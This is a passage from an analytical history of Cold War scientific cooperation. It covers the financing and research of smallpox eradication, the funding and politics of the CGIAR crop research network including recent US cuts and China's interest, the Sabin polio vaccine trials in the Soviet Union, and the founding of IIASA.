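Most cash donations were earmarked for a particular country, and many other gifts came as goods, but the programme also needed money it could spend anywhere, often on routine expenses. In western and central Africa, for example, the United States paid for almost everything except petrol, vehicle repairs and the teams' daily allowances, which American policy did not let it cover. Local governments paid their staff's salaries, and small sums from WHO's regular budget covered the rest, without which most of the programmes there could not have operated.

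WHO's regular budget was hard to shift between regions because each regional office controlled its own allocation and rarely gave any up. By 1970 the Americas had more smallpox money than they could use, while Asia and Africa were short. Henderson's unit spent much of that year agreeing on a new division with regional staff, but then learned that the director-general would not approve it. From 1972 WHO no longer set aside a fixed amount for smallpox. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known cases, Henderson wrote that he could not fund its programme beyond April or May.

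### Research and delivery

The principle behind the vaccine was already public knowledge, since Edward Jenner had discovered it in 1796. The important research of the 1950s and 1960s made the vaccine easier to use and showed where to use it. Most of these improvements were best-effort goods that any country could copy.

Some countries could copy vaccine production methods more easily than others. A heat-stable vaccine had existed since the 1920s, but it was difficult to make. Once laboratories worked out how to produce good freeze-dried vaccine, WHO had to find places where people from other countries could learn the process. The Lister Institute in London was reluctant to train applicants from countries it thought lacked scientific resources. It accepted a South Korean vaccine maker in 1959 only after WHO obtained expert assessments of the candidate and of the facilities in Seoul.

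In 1968 experienced vaccine producers, including Americans, Soviets, Canadians, Britons and Dutch, met to write a common manual, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Brookings Institution, two American think tanks. WHO then sent consultants and equipment to laboratories in affected countries. Publishing the method made it a public good, but laboratories still differed in their skill at applying it. Kenya was soon supplying several of its neighbours, while Nigeria's laboratory never got beyond a few satisfactory experimental batches.

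The forked needle was easier to spread. Its two prongs hold a small amount of vaccine, and the vaccinator pricks the skin with them several times. WHO introduced it in 1968 with a technique Henderson and Arita had devised. The needles cost $5 per thousand, a villager could learn to use one in 10 to 15 minutes, and a vial that had been enough for 20 to 25 people could now vaccinate four or five times as many. By 1970 vaccinators were using the needle in every affected country.

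The third advance was a change of strategy. Early programmes tried to vaccinate nearly everyone and measured progress by counting vaccinations. From 1967, programmes also looked for outbreaks, isolated patients and vaccinated the people around them, and they measured progress by the number of cases. Henderson brought the idea of systematic disease surveillance from the CDC, and Karel Raška, a Czechoslovak epidemiologist at WHO, had promoted it in his own country. Zhdanov's 1958 report had recommended a similar approach, the "Leicester system" from 19th-century England, but the resolution he put to the assembly did not include it. The new strategy had its first big success in western and central Africa, where fieldworkers learned that smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had assumed. Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in the programme there were free of smallpox.

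All this research was cheap. WHO spent about $65,000 on smallpox studies between 1960 and 1965. Delivering the vaccine took some 150,000 health workers, most of them local, and continued through civil wars in Nigeria, East Pakistan and the Horn of Africa. Manela describes teams in South Asia that vaccinated people by force, although he considers this unusual.

Research and vaccine delivery were hard to separate in practice, because staff did most of the research in the field to solve problems they had met there. But a few laboratories and a common manual were enough to improve the vaccine, while getting it to people took the cooperation of every affected government.

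### What it cost and who paid

Manela gives the programme's total price as $98 million. That is only the international part. *Lessons and Benefits*, the official history's closing chapter, estimates that the affected countries spent about another $200 million of their own between 1967 and 1979. The total of roughly $300 million breaks down as follows:

| Source, 1967–1979 | Amount | Share of total |
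|---|---|---|
| Affected countries' own spending (estimate) | about $200 million | 67% |
| WHO regular budget | $33.6 million | 11% |
| United States | $25.0 million | 8% |
| Sweden | $15.7 million | 5% |
| Soviet Union | $8.8 million | 3% |
| All other donors | $17.5 million | 6% |

The American figure leaves out what the United States paid through WHO's regular budget, to which it was the largest contributor. That may partly explain why CSIS puts American spending higher, at $32 million. CSIS may also count aid from before 1967, which some WHO accounts include and the official history does not.

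The Soviet figure understates the country's contribution, which was mostly vaccine, because donors set the value of their own donations. Between 1967 and 1979 the Soviet Union supplied more than 60% of the 407 million doses that went through WHO, at a stated value of $3.5 million. That is about $14 or less per thousand doses, while production in industrialized countries cost $30 to $40. If all Soviet vaccine was valued this low, a realistic price would raise the Soviet contribution to roughly $18–24 million, close to the American one.

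The Soviet Union donated far more vaccine than the United States. It gave 1.4 billion doses directly to other countries between 1958 and 1979, the figure CSIS uses, and another 298 million through WHO by 1984. The United States gave 190 million directly and 2.4 million through WHO. The Soviet Union therefore gave about four-fifths of the donated vaccine, but a smaller, unknown share of all the vaccine used, because by 1971 laboratories in the affected regions were making about 250 million doses a year. Manela concludes that the Soviets provided nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses the campaign used, but that total appears to include only donations.

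#### Why a bargain was short of money

In 1967 smallpox cost the world more than $1.35 billion, according to the official history. About $1 billion of that was the lost output of people who died, a figure extrapolated from a study of India. Rich countries bore about $350 million, mostly for vaccinating people against a disease they no longer had at home. In 1968 smallpox cost the United States alone $150 million, including $93 million for vaccinations and $42 million in missed work.

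CSIS reports that the benefits of eradication exceeded its costs by 400 to 1. A ratio that high depends on counting savings far into the future. Savings of $1.35 billion a year forever, discounted at 3% a year, have a present value of $45 billion. That is about 460 times the international spending of $98 million, but only 150 times the total spending of $300 million. The lower ratio is fairer because it includes what the affected countries spent.

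The estimates of what the United States saved vary even more. The official history repeats a claim that the country recovers its contribution every 26 days. The 1968 study implies that recovering it takes about two months. CSIS and the Science History Institute say the United States had been spending only $15–20 million a year on smallpox control, which probably leaves out much of what the 1968 study counted. Even on that figure, the country would have recovered its $25 million within two years.

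On the 1968 figures, the United States was losing more because of smallpox in one year than all the international donors together spent in thirteen. It had enough at stake to pay for everything itself, as in Olson's privileged group. Yet the programme was short of money almost from start to finish. American money alone could not have eradicated smallpox, because every affected government had to take part, but it could have removed the shortage. The official history attributes the shortage to doubts left over from the malaria campaign, planning cycles of three to five years, and the weak political appeal of preventing illness. It adds that most governments' interest was difficult to hold for more than five or six years.

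Sweden, a neutral country that had no smallpox and had not proposed the eradication campaign, did much to close the funding gap. Its contributions rose sharply from 1974, when the campaign in India was proving much harder than expected. By 1979 it had supplied nearly half of all the cash in WHO's smallpox account, more than twice as much as the United States.

### Explaining the cooperation

CSIS attributes the superpowers' success to three factors: WHO acted as a go-between, the effort served each country's interests, and health experts could work without much political interference. Archival evidence supports all three, though each needs qualifying.

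WHO's name and meetings were indispensable. WHO gave the rivals a place to work together and, as Manela points out, allowed them to credit it for successes that neither would have credited to the other. It could also send respected outsiders to judge the results. But its bureaucracy was often an obstacle. Its leaders doubted the programme, and its regional offices often considered basic health care more important.

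Both countries stood to gain from eradicating smallpox, but that does not explain why they waited. Imported cases and the cost of vaccination were as much of a problem for the United States in 1958 as in 1965. But by 1965, malaria eradication had failed and President Johnson needed a popular international cause.

The experts had unusual freedom. The CDC's director, David Sencer, diverted staff and money to Bangladesh, reasoning that this protected Americans, and few people questioned him. Manela suggests that after approving the programme, leaders paid it little attention, partly because they could not easily use it to put pressure on other governments. The experts' freedom may therefore have depended on their work mattering little to the rivalry between their countries, and it would be harder to reproduce in a field that leaders consider decisive.

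Manela gives more weight to rivalry. The Soviet Union proposed eradication partly to challenge an American campaign, and the United States joined partly to improve its standing in the countries where the two were competing. CSIS's text makes much the same point, although its list of factors omits competition. Competition had also held the programme back. For seven years Washington had little interest in helping a Soviet initiative succeed, and rivalry started to help only when the United States could take a leading part.

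Bhattacharya and Campani object to the emphasis on the superpowers and the official history's focus on the years after 1967. They argue that between 1958 and 1967, national programmes supplied the evidence that eradication was possible. India ran pilot projects in 1960 and 1961, one district in each state, and started a national campaign in 1962. Pakistan did the same after trials in two eastern districts with 7.6 million people. WHO confirmed Burma free of smallpox in 1966. Reported cases in South America fell from 9,718 in 1962 to 3,092 in 1966.

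The worldwide numbers are less persuasive. Countries reported 93,132 cases in 1959, 122,927 in 1963 and 67,784 in 1966. If 10 to 15 million people were catching smallpox each year, those reports covered little more than 1% of cases at best, and a change in reporting could easily hide a real change in the number of cases or create the appearance of one. The records of individual countries are better evidence that the early work mattered.

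Bhattacharya and Campani are right about the larger point. The affected countries paid two-thirds of the cost, provided most of the workers and, with their allies, won the 1966 budget vote. Soviet vaccine and American staff were probably necessary too, especially in the early years. The case is therefore good evidence that two rivals can contribute to a common programme, but weaker evidence that their contributions alone can sustain one.

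Smallpox was also an unusually favourable case. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history, warns against using the campaign as a template even for other diseases, because no other human infection had the same combination of an obvious rash, no animal host and a cheap, durable vaccine. Even with these advantages, it describes the margin between success and failure as narrow in several countries.

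### The weapons programme

Governments needed proof that smallpox was gone before they would stop vaccinating. WHO waited at least two years after a region's last known case and then sent in a commission of independent scientists, including some of the most sceptical. When a commission visited Indonesia in 1974, the authorities let its members go anywhere, see any record and question anyone. Most other countries followed that example. In all, 22 commissions visited 63 countries.

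The commissions were looking only for the disease, not for weapons. While the Soviet Union was helping to eradicate smallpox, it was secretly developing the virus as a weapon. Manela mentions this only briefly, citing a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a history by Jonathan Tucker. This is serious evidence, but Manela cites no Soviet documents. He also does not say whether the Soviet health officials who worked with Henderson knew about the weapons work, or whether the joint programme helped the weapons work.

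In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, the Russian virologist Sandakhchiev recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union each feared at the time that the other might turn smallpox research into weapons. Later there was strong pressure to destroy the remaining research stocks to build confidence. He objected that destroying the virus in civilian laboratories would not settle questions about secret military ones.

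Henderson remembered the collaboration as almost free of Cold War trouble. The one exception he recalled was a Soviet co-author's refusal to let the final report quote the dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela thinks Henderson exaggerated how smoothly things went. Even a good working relationship could leave the Soviet weapons programme undetected. The two sides could test vaccine, compare specimens and count cases, but American officials could not have learned from these checks what Soviet military scientists were doing with the same virus.

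The United States still gained from eradication, and the vaccine it shared was no use as a weapon. But eradication made the Soviet smallpox weapons programme more dangerous. As countries stopped vaccinating, more people grew up without immunity, so any government that had secretly kept the virus as a weapon posed a greater threat.

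## International crop research and the absence of the Soviet Union

The Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR) is a network of research centres that develop better crops and farming methods for poorer countries. Governments, foundations and international bodies set it up in 1971, while the smallpox campaign was still under way, and it has lasted 55 years. Its members pay for open-ended research whose results anyone can use, and in that respect it is closer to the Venice plan than smallpox eradication was. But the Soviet Union never joined, and China joined only in 1984.

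### Four centres in need of money

The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, started a crop programme in Mexico in 1943. Its scientists, among them the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, used genes from Japan to breed short, sturdy wheat that could carry more grain. Farmers received the new varieties in 1961, and Mexican wheat yields doubled in seven years, according to CGIAR's official history by former staff member Selçuk Özgediz.

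Rockefeller wanted to repeat this with rice in Asia. It hoped to build an institute and have the main rice-growing countries pay the running costs, but they showed little interest. The Ford Foundation, another American charity, then paid for construction, and the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) began in the Philippines in 1960. Mexico's president visited it in 1962 and wanted something similar. In 1966 the Mexican programme became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, known by its Spanish initials as CIMMYT. The foundations added centres for tropical farming in Nigeria and Colombia a year later.

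By 1971 each foundation was paying $3 million a year. The four centres needed $10 million between them and expected to need $16 million by 1975. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, had anticipated the funding problem. In October 1969 he proposed that the Bank, the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the United Nations Development Programme jointly organize long-term support. John Hannah, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID), had already said that the United States would consider paying up to a quarter of the total. Such an offer encourages other donors to give, because every $3 they contribute can bring another $1 from the United States.

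CGIAR started in May 1971 with 17 members. Eight were the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. The others were American foundations, two regional development banks, a Canadian research agency and the three sponsoring organizations.

### How the four principles worked

The founders chose the name "consultative group" because "consortium" sounded like a firmer commitment. CGIAR was not a legal entity and had no binding charter, and its members decided by consensus. The World Bank provided the chairman and the office. Governments could join easily because they gave up so little, but the same informality made CGIAR hard to reform. In 1998 a review panel led by the Canadian Maurice Strong proposed turning it into a legal corporation with a central board and a full-time chief executive. The members resisted, as they had resisted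 every earlier plan to centralize power.

Donors also kept control of their money, each deciding which centres to support and how much to give, with no quotas or common fund. Özgediz thinks aid agencies liked CGIAR partly for this reason. But under this rule, fashionable work can attract plenty of money while equally important work is underfunded, which could easily happen in an AI safety fund too. At first, the World Bank countered this by acting as a "balancing donor", using its own contribution to fill gaps left by other donors. In the 1990s it switched to matching what others gave, which put more money into activities that were already popular.

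The centres were legally independent, each with its own international board. When the potato centre in Peru joined in 1973, only Peruvians and Americans sat on its board, and CGIAR's scientific advisers questioned whether it was international. The centre gave three seats to members nominated by CGIAR, which later became the rule at every centre. Outside experts reviewed each centre about every five years. Independence gave scientists freedom in their work, but each centre had to raise its own money, so they competed for the same donors. Mergers were also difficult. The founders had meant to put two African livestock centres under a single board, but this took nearly 20 years.

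The scientific advice came from a Technical Advisory Committee, whose members served as individuals. Half came from developing countries. Most donor representatives were not scientists and relied on the committee to tell them what was worth funding. It deliberated slowly, considering fish farming eleven times, vegetables nine times and the water buffalo seven times between 1971 and 1976. Its influence faded as donors grew more assertive. In 1989 they added forestry to CGIAR's work before the committee had finished studying the question, and they later insisted on two institutes where it had recommended one. The committee lost more influence when the World Bank stopped filling funding gaps, because the Bank's money had backed its advice.

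### Growth, earmarks and reform

CGIAR's funding grew almost sevenfold between 1972 and 1980, or about 27% a year before adjusting for inflation. Growth then slowed to about 8% a year up to 1988, when 37 of CGIAR's 49 members were donors, according to its *1988/89 Annual Report* (1989).

| Year | CGIAR funding, not adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|
| 1972 | $21 million |
| 1980 | $141 million |
| 1988 | about $262 million |
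| 1992 | $251 million pledged, against needs of $332 million |
| 2009 | $606 million |

The network then expanded from 13 centres to 18, but the extra money that its members expected did not arrive. In a policy paper, CGIAR (1994) forecast that core funding, which a centre can spend as it sees fit, would fall by 17% for the 13 older centres between 1990 and 1994, or by 33% after inflation. It expected shortfalls in American funding to make the drop larger.

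CGIAR's chairman, Ismail Serageldin, obtained a one-off $20 million from the World Bank, which paid $1 for every $2 of new money from others. The centres also cut staff. CGIAR declared its 1994 research programme fully funded, but it reached full funding partly by counting projects it had previously left out. Some of the later growth in the table therefore reflects this wider definition.

Meanwhile, the share of donor money earmarked for particular projects rose from 36% in 1992 to nearly 60% in the following decade, and some centres were in serious financial trouble. A World Bank evaluation warned about the growth in earmarking and found CGIAR "less focused" because a smaller share of its resources went to raising farm productivity. Özgediz writes that donors also kept asking the centres to work together more closely but offered little new money for joint work, so each centre still had good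 reason to look after its own projects.

The first attempt to fix this created large joint programmes that were supposed to cover half of all CGIAR research within five years. They never came close, and they drew some money away from the centres' core work. A bigger reform followed between 2008 and 2011. Donors would pay into a common fund, much as McNamara had suggested in 1969, and the fund would finance 15 research programmes instead of individual centres. The plan let donors give either to the whole portfolio or to a chosen programme. Donors asked for and got a third option, which passed their money straight to a centre of their choice instead of pooling it.

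CGIAR has centralized further since 2020 under the name One CGIAR. Candelaria (2024) argues in *The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) as an International Agricultural Research Center* that this made it easier for the Gates Foundation and private companies to expand their influence. The foundation gave IRRI $13.4 million in 2022, more than any government did. But it had given $15.2 million in 2019, before One CGIAR began, so IRRI's accounts are weak evidence that centralization increased the foundation's influence. They do show that a network of governments can come to depend heavily on one private donor.

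### Harvests and the credit for them

New varieties spread fast. By the mid-1970s, they covered almost 30% of rice land in India and about 65% in the Philippines. According to one large study, modern wheat and rice added more than 40 million tons to developing countries' harvests between 1970 and 1983. CGIAR's institutions also trained more than 16,000 scientists in that period. Another study found that each dollar spent on CGIAR research led to $9 worth of extra food in developing countries. The Pulitzer Center's *For the World’s Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026) cites a review of five decades of agricultural science that found a return of more than $10 per dollar.

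CGIAR's share of the credit is harder to determine. National scientists adapted the seeds to local conditions, and farmers needed fertilizer and often irrigation to benefit fully. Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026) accepts that the centres cannot take all the credit for the doubling of rice yields and the tripling of wheat and maize yields. It also claims that productivity would be "a fraction of current levels" without them, which goes too far, since national programmes and seed companies would surely have bred some better crops anyway. The Crawford Fund is also hardly neutral, since it is named after the first chairman of CGIAR's technical committee.

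Critics such as Candelaria also point to the loss of traditional rice varieties and harm from farm chemicals. The early gains went mostly to farmers with good, well-watered land, and a 1970 Rockefeller report acknowledged that the new methods were of little use in dry uplands. Some later research did not suit local needs. In Central America, for example, breeders looked for one ideal high-yielding bean, but people there ate many different kinds.

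None of this undoes the gains in harvests, and even a return much smaller than $9 per dollar would have justified the cost. CGIAR was better at producing seeds than at building the institutions that could use them. It set up a separate centre to strengthen national research systems, but closed it after about 20 years because reviewers found that it had only a modest effect.

### A Western network

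CGIAR's founding government donors were the United States, its allies and neutral Sweden. Unlike smallpox eradication, it was therefore not a programme in which the superpowers shared research.

Historians describe the network as partly a means of containing communism. Candelaria traces IRRI to the American belief, after the Second World War, that poverty and hunger made Asian countries vulnerable to communism. William Gaud, the head of USAID, named the "Green Revolution" in 1968, contrasting it with the Soviets' red revolution. But Mexico and India had their own plans for farming and used the centres to pursue them.

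The choice of sponsors also made it hard for the Soviet Union to join CGIAR, which the United States had helped design. The World Bank ran CGIAR's office and FAO housed the secretariat of its technical committee, and the Soviet Union had stayed out of both institutions. By contrast, both superpowers belonged to the World Health Organization, through which they worked together against smallpox.

The Soviet Union had plenty of crop scientists, with about 1,100 agricultural research institutes shortly before its collapse, according to CGIAR's 1994 paper. Yet in 20 years CIMMYT received only four Soviet wheat trainees and six visiting scientists. In RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996), CIMMYT wheat scientist Matt Reynolds attributed this partly to Soviet restrictions on visits and on the exchange of breeding material, which he said had made cooperation "complicated" or extremely limited. Reynolds spoke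 from the Western side, but a World Bank study of Azerbaijan also found that Soviet agricultural research had avoided links with foreign centres and scientists.

The Soviet Union did not help fund CGIAR, but it took little from it either, so it was hardly a free rider. CGIAR's seeds were close to a public good, but a government could still keep them from its own farmers. Some of the crops would have been of little use in Russia anyway, because the centres worked mainly for warmer countries.

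### What crossed the divide

The potato centre in Peru did exchange breeding material and information with Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. From 1983, CGIAR's board for plant genetic resources provided the secretariat for a European programme to conserve crop varieties, in which eastern European countries took part. A shared seed collection suits rivals fairly well, because each can send a sample and still keep the original.

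The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated on agriculture directly, outside CGIAR. In June 1973, during Leonid Brezhnev's visit to the United States, they signed an agreement to exchange scientists, plant material and crop forecasts. The forecasts mattered to the US government because large Soviet grain purchases had caught it by surprise the year before. Under the agreement, each government could decide what to hand over. The two countries could therefore cooperate on farming without a common fund, but this is weak evidence of whether they would have paid into one.

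The Soviet Union began formal cooperation with CGIAR centres only in 1990, at the very end of the Cold War, when it signed memoranda with two of them. One, in Syria, worked on farming in dry areas, and the other, in India, worked on crops such as sorghum and chickpeas. Soviet scientists and their partners collected seeds together, exchanged samples and did a little joint breeding.

After the Soviet Union broke up, CGIAR's 1994 paper still called its work in the former Soviet bloc "limited" and recommended keeping it that way. The centres were short of money, and CGIAR existed to help developing countries. Western aid rules put eight former Soviet republics in the Caucasus and Central Asia in that category, but not Russia. Many donors had money for the former bloc, but they usually managed it through different offices from those that funded CGIAR. The paper proposed that centres work there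 only if someone else covered the full cost.

Rivalry therefore explains only part of the Soviet absence. CGIAR was built as an aid programme, and a large industrial country did not fit well into it, even when that country was no longer an enemy. Relations slowly improved. In 1995 Russia, Cuba and Vietnam were among the countries that signed a treaty recognizing IRRI as an international organization. Russian officials or scientists were due to attend CGIAR's annual meeting the following year, and Reynolds was eager to obtain the region's little-known wheats.

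### India and the international label

An international label could help crop research expand even when relations with the United States were poor, as in India. In December 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped American economic aid to India, including $87 million already in the pipeline, because India had gone to war with Pakistan. India had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union that August, and anti-American feeling was strong. American university teams that had helped build India's agricultural colleges had to end their work. Yet on March 28, 1972, India signed an agreement for a new CGIAR centre in Hyderabad, the International Crops Research Institute for the Semi-Arid Tropics (ICRISAT).

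ICRISAT had American roots too. The Rockefeller Foundation developed the idea in 1970, and the Ford Foundation negotiated with India on CGIAR's behalf. The first director, Ralph Cummings, had led Rockefeller's field staff in India from 1956. But the official sponsors were the World Bank and two United Nations bodies, so Indian politicians could present the centre at home as an international one. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi laid the foundation stone in 1975 and praised the centre as a model for relations between nations. In 1979 Charan Singh, her bitter opponent and by then prime minister, dedicated the finished campus.

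The label let India's government accept help that it could no longer comfortably accept from Washington, but it would probably have achieved little if India had not wanted the research. About 70% of India's farmland depended on rain, and its five-year plan from 1969 had already set aside money for the crops that grow there. India was also a host and a beneficiary, which is an easier role than being a rival asked to share the funding.

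Syria, which had close ties to Moscow, made a similar choice when it agreed to host the dry-areas centre in the 1970s. The centre had worked near Aleppo for decades when armed gangs looted it in 2012, during the civil war. Opponents of the government denounced it as a bastion of the Assad regime, giving more weight to its long association with its host than to its international charter.

### China as partner and member

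China has a much longer record with CGIAR. It began working with the centres in 1971 and joined in 1984, according to CGIAR's account. In 1971 China and the United States were starting to repair relations, partly because both feared the Soviet Union, and they had established full diplomatic ties five years before China joined. China's entry is good evidence that a communist government could work inside a Western-funded network, but weaker evidence that rivals can cooperate, because China was then moving closer to the United States.

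The partners exchanged seeds, trained staff and bred new varieties. CGIAR estimates that three decades of joint wheat research added as much as 10.7 million tons to China's output, worth $3.4 billion. Although this is CGIAR's own figure and appears to be the top of a range, China probably gained far more than it paid. Its direct contribution to IRRI, for instance, was $1.85 million in 2018 and $0.52 million in 2022. The unequal gain was easy to tolerate because better Chinese harvests posed no obvious threat to the United States.

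Politics did interfere once China was a member. In 1989 CGIAR wanted a global programme of vegetable research and considered giving the lead to an established centre in Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. The technical committee postponed a visit to the centre while CGIAR talked to Beijing. China then blocked the centre's admission for political reasons, Özgediz writes. CGIAR worked by consensus, so a determined objection was enough. The dispute was about the centre's location, not about vegetables or what China might learn from the research. China and Taiwan have managed to coexist at a lower level, and both helped fund IRRI between 2020 and 2022.

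### American cuts and Chinese interest

CGIAR now faces its worst funding problem since the early 1990s. It approved a shared budget of $221 million for 2026, down from $344 million for 2025 (CGIAR, 2025). The fall in actual spending is smaller, since CGIAR expected to spend only about $264 million in 2025. Donors have earmarked 46% of the new contributions.

CGIAR controls even less of the money than that suggests. The budget includes $9.7 million from a 2% charge on money that donors send to the centres outside the shared programmes, which implies about $485 million of such giving. If so, CGIAR could allocate only about 15% of all donor money across its whole portfolio. CGIAR has matched 80% of the separately funded projects, by value, to its shared programmes, according to one of its council papers (CGIAR, 2026). This gives a better picture of the work but does not allow CGIAR to reallocate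 the money.

The decline began before the latest American cuts. Ismahane Elouafi, who heads CGIAR, said in Food Tank's *The climate is changing and science has answers* (2025) that she had been "very concerned" since the Covid-19 pandemic. Other governments have cut back too. Britain reduced its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income, according to SAIFood's *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships*.

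But the American withdrawal was unusually abrupt. USAID had been spending about $150 million a year on agricultural science at universities, companies and international centres when the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025. The cuts left a $60 million gap at CIMMYT. With other donors also cutting back, the centre lost roughly 40% of its budget, according to Pulitzer Center's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a spending bill with $175 million for agricultural research. By July, the administration was remaking USAID's university laboratories and abandoning their global purpose, according to *Inside the 'America First' makeover of a global hunger program* (Horn-Muller, 2026).

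CGIAR says in its appeal to Washington that it supplies most of the genetic material used in American crop breeding. If that is right, the United States has a strong interest in keeping the network running. But the country can keep using the existing seeds even if it stops paying. The damage from leaving comes later, because research takes years to reach the field. Philip Pardey, an economist at the University of Minnesota, told the Pulitzer Center that cuts made now will affect farm productivity in the 2030s and 2040s. The government that makes the cuts may therefore leave office long before its farmers notice the effects.

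China, which now spends twice as much on agricultural research as the United States, took an interest in the gap. CIMMYT's director, Bram Govaerts, reported more visits from Chinese scientists, businesses and officials during 2025. Mexican officials worried publicly that China might want to move the centre closer to China in return for its support. In November the State Department warned Congress that this would give China access to valuable data, and promised CIMMYT $32 million.

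That money came from an American fund for countering Chinese influence. As with smallpox in the 1960s, rivalry gave Washington a reason to pay for shared research, this time to keep China from taking over. But it was a single payment, and Francisco Bencosme, who led USAID's China policy until 2025, cautioned that nobody could count on another.

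## Polio vaccine trials, a joint systems institute and nuclear safety

Smallpox vaccine and wheat seeds were fairly safe to give an enemy. Other Cold War exchanges involved live viruses, advanced planning methods and nuclear weapons, so they show more about what rivals will share when the material is sensitive.

### An American vaccine and Soviet children

In 1956 the American virologist Albert Sabin had a promising polio vaccine and too few people to test it on. People could swallow the vaccine, which contained live virus that he had weakened by growing it repeatedly in monkey kidney cells. He had tried it on 30 volunteers in an Ohio prison, but millions of American children had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine, which used killed virus. The charity that helped fund Sabin's research had also lost interest in another mass trial, because faulty batches of Salk's vaccine had paralysed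 about 200 people in 1955.

The Soviet Union had growing polio epidemics and no vaccine of its own. In January 1956 a group of its virologists, including Mikhail Chumakov, came to the United States to learn how to make Salk's vaccine. Franklin's *A Cold War vaccine* describes a closely supervised trip. The State Department made the visitors travel by train and had to give them special permission to visit Pittsburgh, where Salk worked, because the city was closed to Soviet citizens. American observers were convinced that at least one of the "doctors" worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

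The group also visited Sabin in Cincinnati. The FBI interrogated him twice before he went to the Soviet Union for a month in June. There he agreed to send virus strains to Viktor Zhdanov's health ministry, two years before Zhdanov proposed eradicating smallpox. State Department officials worried that the Soviets could turn the samples into biological weapons, but they approved the shipment. The risk was probably small, because polio was already spreading in Soviet cities and Sabin had spent years making his strains less harmful.

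The first strains went to Anatoly Smorodintsev, a virologist in Leningrad, while Chumakov set up production of the Salk vaccine. Chumakov soon lost faith in the Salk vaccine because it was expensive, hard to give and uneven in strength. In July 1958 he asked Sabin for as much of the live vaccine as possible, but the health ministry saw no need for a second vaccine. According to Chumakov's son, Chumakov bypassed the ministry by calling Anastas Mikoyan, the member of the ruling Politburo responsible for public health, on a Kremlin telephone.

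In 1959 Soviet doctors gave the vaccine to ten million children, by dropper or in sweets. By the end of 1960 they had vaccinated 77 million people under 20, and another 23 million people in eastern Europe had received it. Officials told parents when to bring their children and made sure they came. Sabin, who visited in 1959, thought vaccination on this scale would have been impossible in the United States.

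#### How outsiders checked the results

The Soviet trials had no placebo group. More than 1.3 million American children had earlier taken part in a randomized trial of Salk's vaccine, in which neither doctors nor families knew which children received it. Polio cases rise and fall from year to year, so a drop after mass vaccination is weaker evidence than a difference between two randomly chosen groups. *Fool's-gold science*, which defends large observational trials, notes that the Soviet ones began with 20,000 children. Chumakov said he used no controls because his only aim was to wipe out polio.

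When Sabin's supporters heard strong Soviet results at a Washington conference in June 1959, they feared that others would dismiss them as propaganda. John Paul, a virologist at Yale, persuaded WHO to send his colleague Dorothy Horstmann to investigate. She spent six weeks in Moscow, Leningrad, Tashkent and Riga, where she found good laboratories and concluded that the vaccine "may have played a significant role" in the fall in cases. WHO circulated her report without publishing it. Horstmann later wrote that it had revived interest in the vaccine and opened the way to large American trials. In August 1960 the US surgeon general approved the manufacture of Sabin's vaccine.

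Smorodintsev claimed that putting the vaccine in sweets weakened it, so Chumakov sent samples to Sabin and to the US National Institutes of Health, where tests confirmed their strength. Further evidence came from East Germany, which used the vaccine in 1960 and almost eliminated polio within a year, according to *Die Impfaktion gegen Poliomyelitis in der DDR im Jahr 1960* (Wanke and Bruns, 2022).

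#### Money, credit and the 1958 agreement

The two countries had no common budget. American donors helped pay for the discovery, and the Soviet state paid for the mass trials. Each government controlled its own part, so either could have stopped the work by refusing a visa or a shipment.

In January 1958 the two governments signed the Lacy-Zarubin agreement on exchanges in science, technology and the arts. The history website Bunk credits it with giving "crucial structure" to their cooperation on health. The agreement may have made later travel easier, but it cannot explain how the work began, because Sabin had sent his first strains in 1956. The political thaw after Stalin's death and the friendship between Sabin and Chumakov explain more.

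They shared the science with each other, but Soviet officials were less open with the public about where the vaccine came from. Smorodintsev tested a "Leningrad vaccine" that he had derived from Sabin's strains, and in July 1959 the newspaper *Izvestia* credited him with the invention. Sabin telegraphed Chumakov, who issued a correction through the Soviet news agency within days. The Soviet Union later exported the vaccine as "the communist vaccine", and a Soviet history of public health published in 1968 again left Sabin out. A deputy health minister apologized to him the next year. The quarrels strained the partnership but did not end it, and the United States still got a tested vaccine.

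### An institute with two vetoes

The polio work depended heavily on two scientists, while the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) was an attempt at more permanent cooperation. It grew out of a 1966 proposal by President Johnson's staff for an institute that would study problems common to all advanced economies, such as pollution, traffic and the running of large enterprises. Its researchers would use systems analysis, which means building mathematical models of how the parts of a complicated system affect one another.

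McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, reconstructs the negotiations from American documents and interviews with the founders. The US government hoped that contact with the West would make Soviet power milder or its eventual break-up safer, while the Soviet government hoped to learn American management methods. The American negotiators hardly mentioned their political aim in public and promoted the institute on the merits of its research.

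East Germany's status was the main obstacle to the joint systems institute. The Soviet Union wanted to raise East Germany's international standing, while the United States and West Germany did not recognize it as a state. Largely because of this dispute, the Soviets, Poles and East Germans stayed away from a planning meeting in England in June 1968. To get around the problem, scientific academies and similar bodies joined instead of governments. These bodies were only partly independent. At a "completely informal and unofficial" meeting in London in 1970, all four negotiators confirmed that they had authority to speak for their governments.

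Twelve organizations signed the charter in October 1972. IIASA credits six years of effort by Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, but Johnson left office in January 1969, and President Nixon's administration completed the work. That is more encouraging than if Johnson had completed it himself, because US support continued after the White House changed parties.

#### Dues, votes and topics

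The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of the dues, and the other members split the rest equally. On the planned budget of $3 million, that meant $1 million for each superpower and $100,000 for each of the other ten founders. The negotiators had considered basing dues on national income or science budgets, but even countries that would have paid less under those formulas, such as Poland, preferred the simpler rule.

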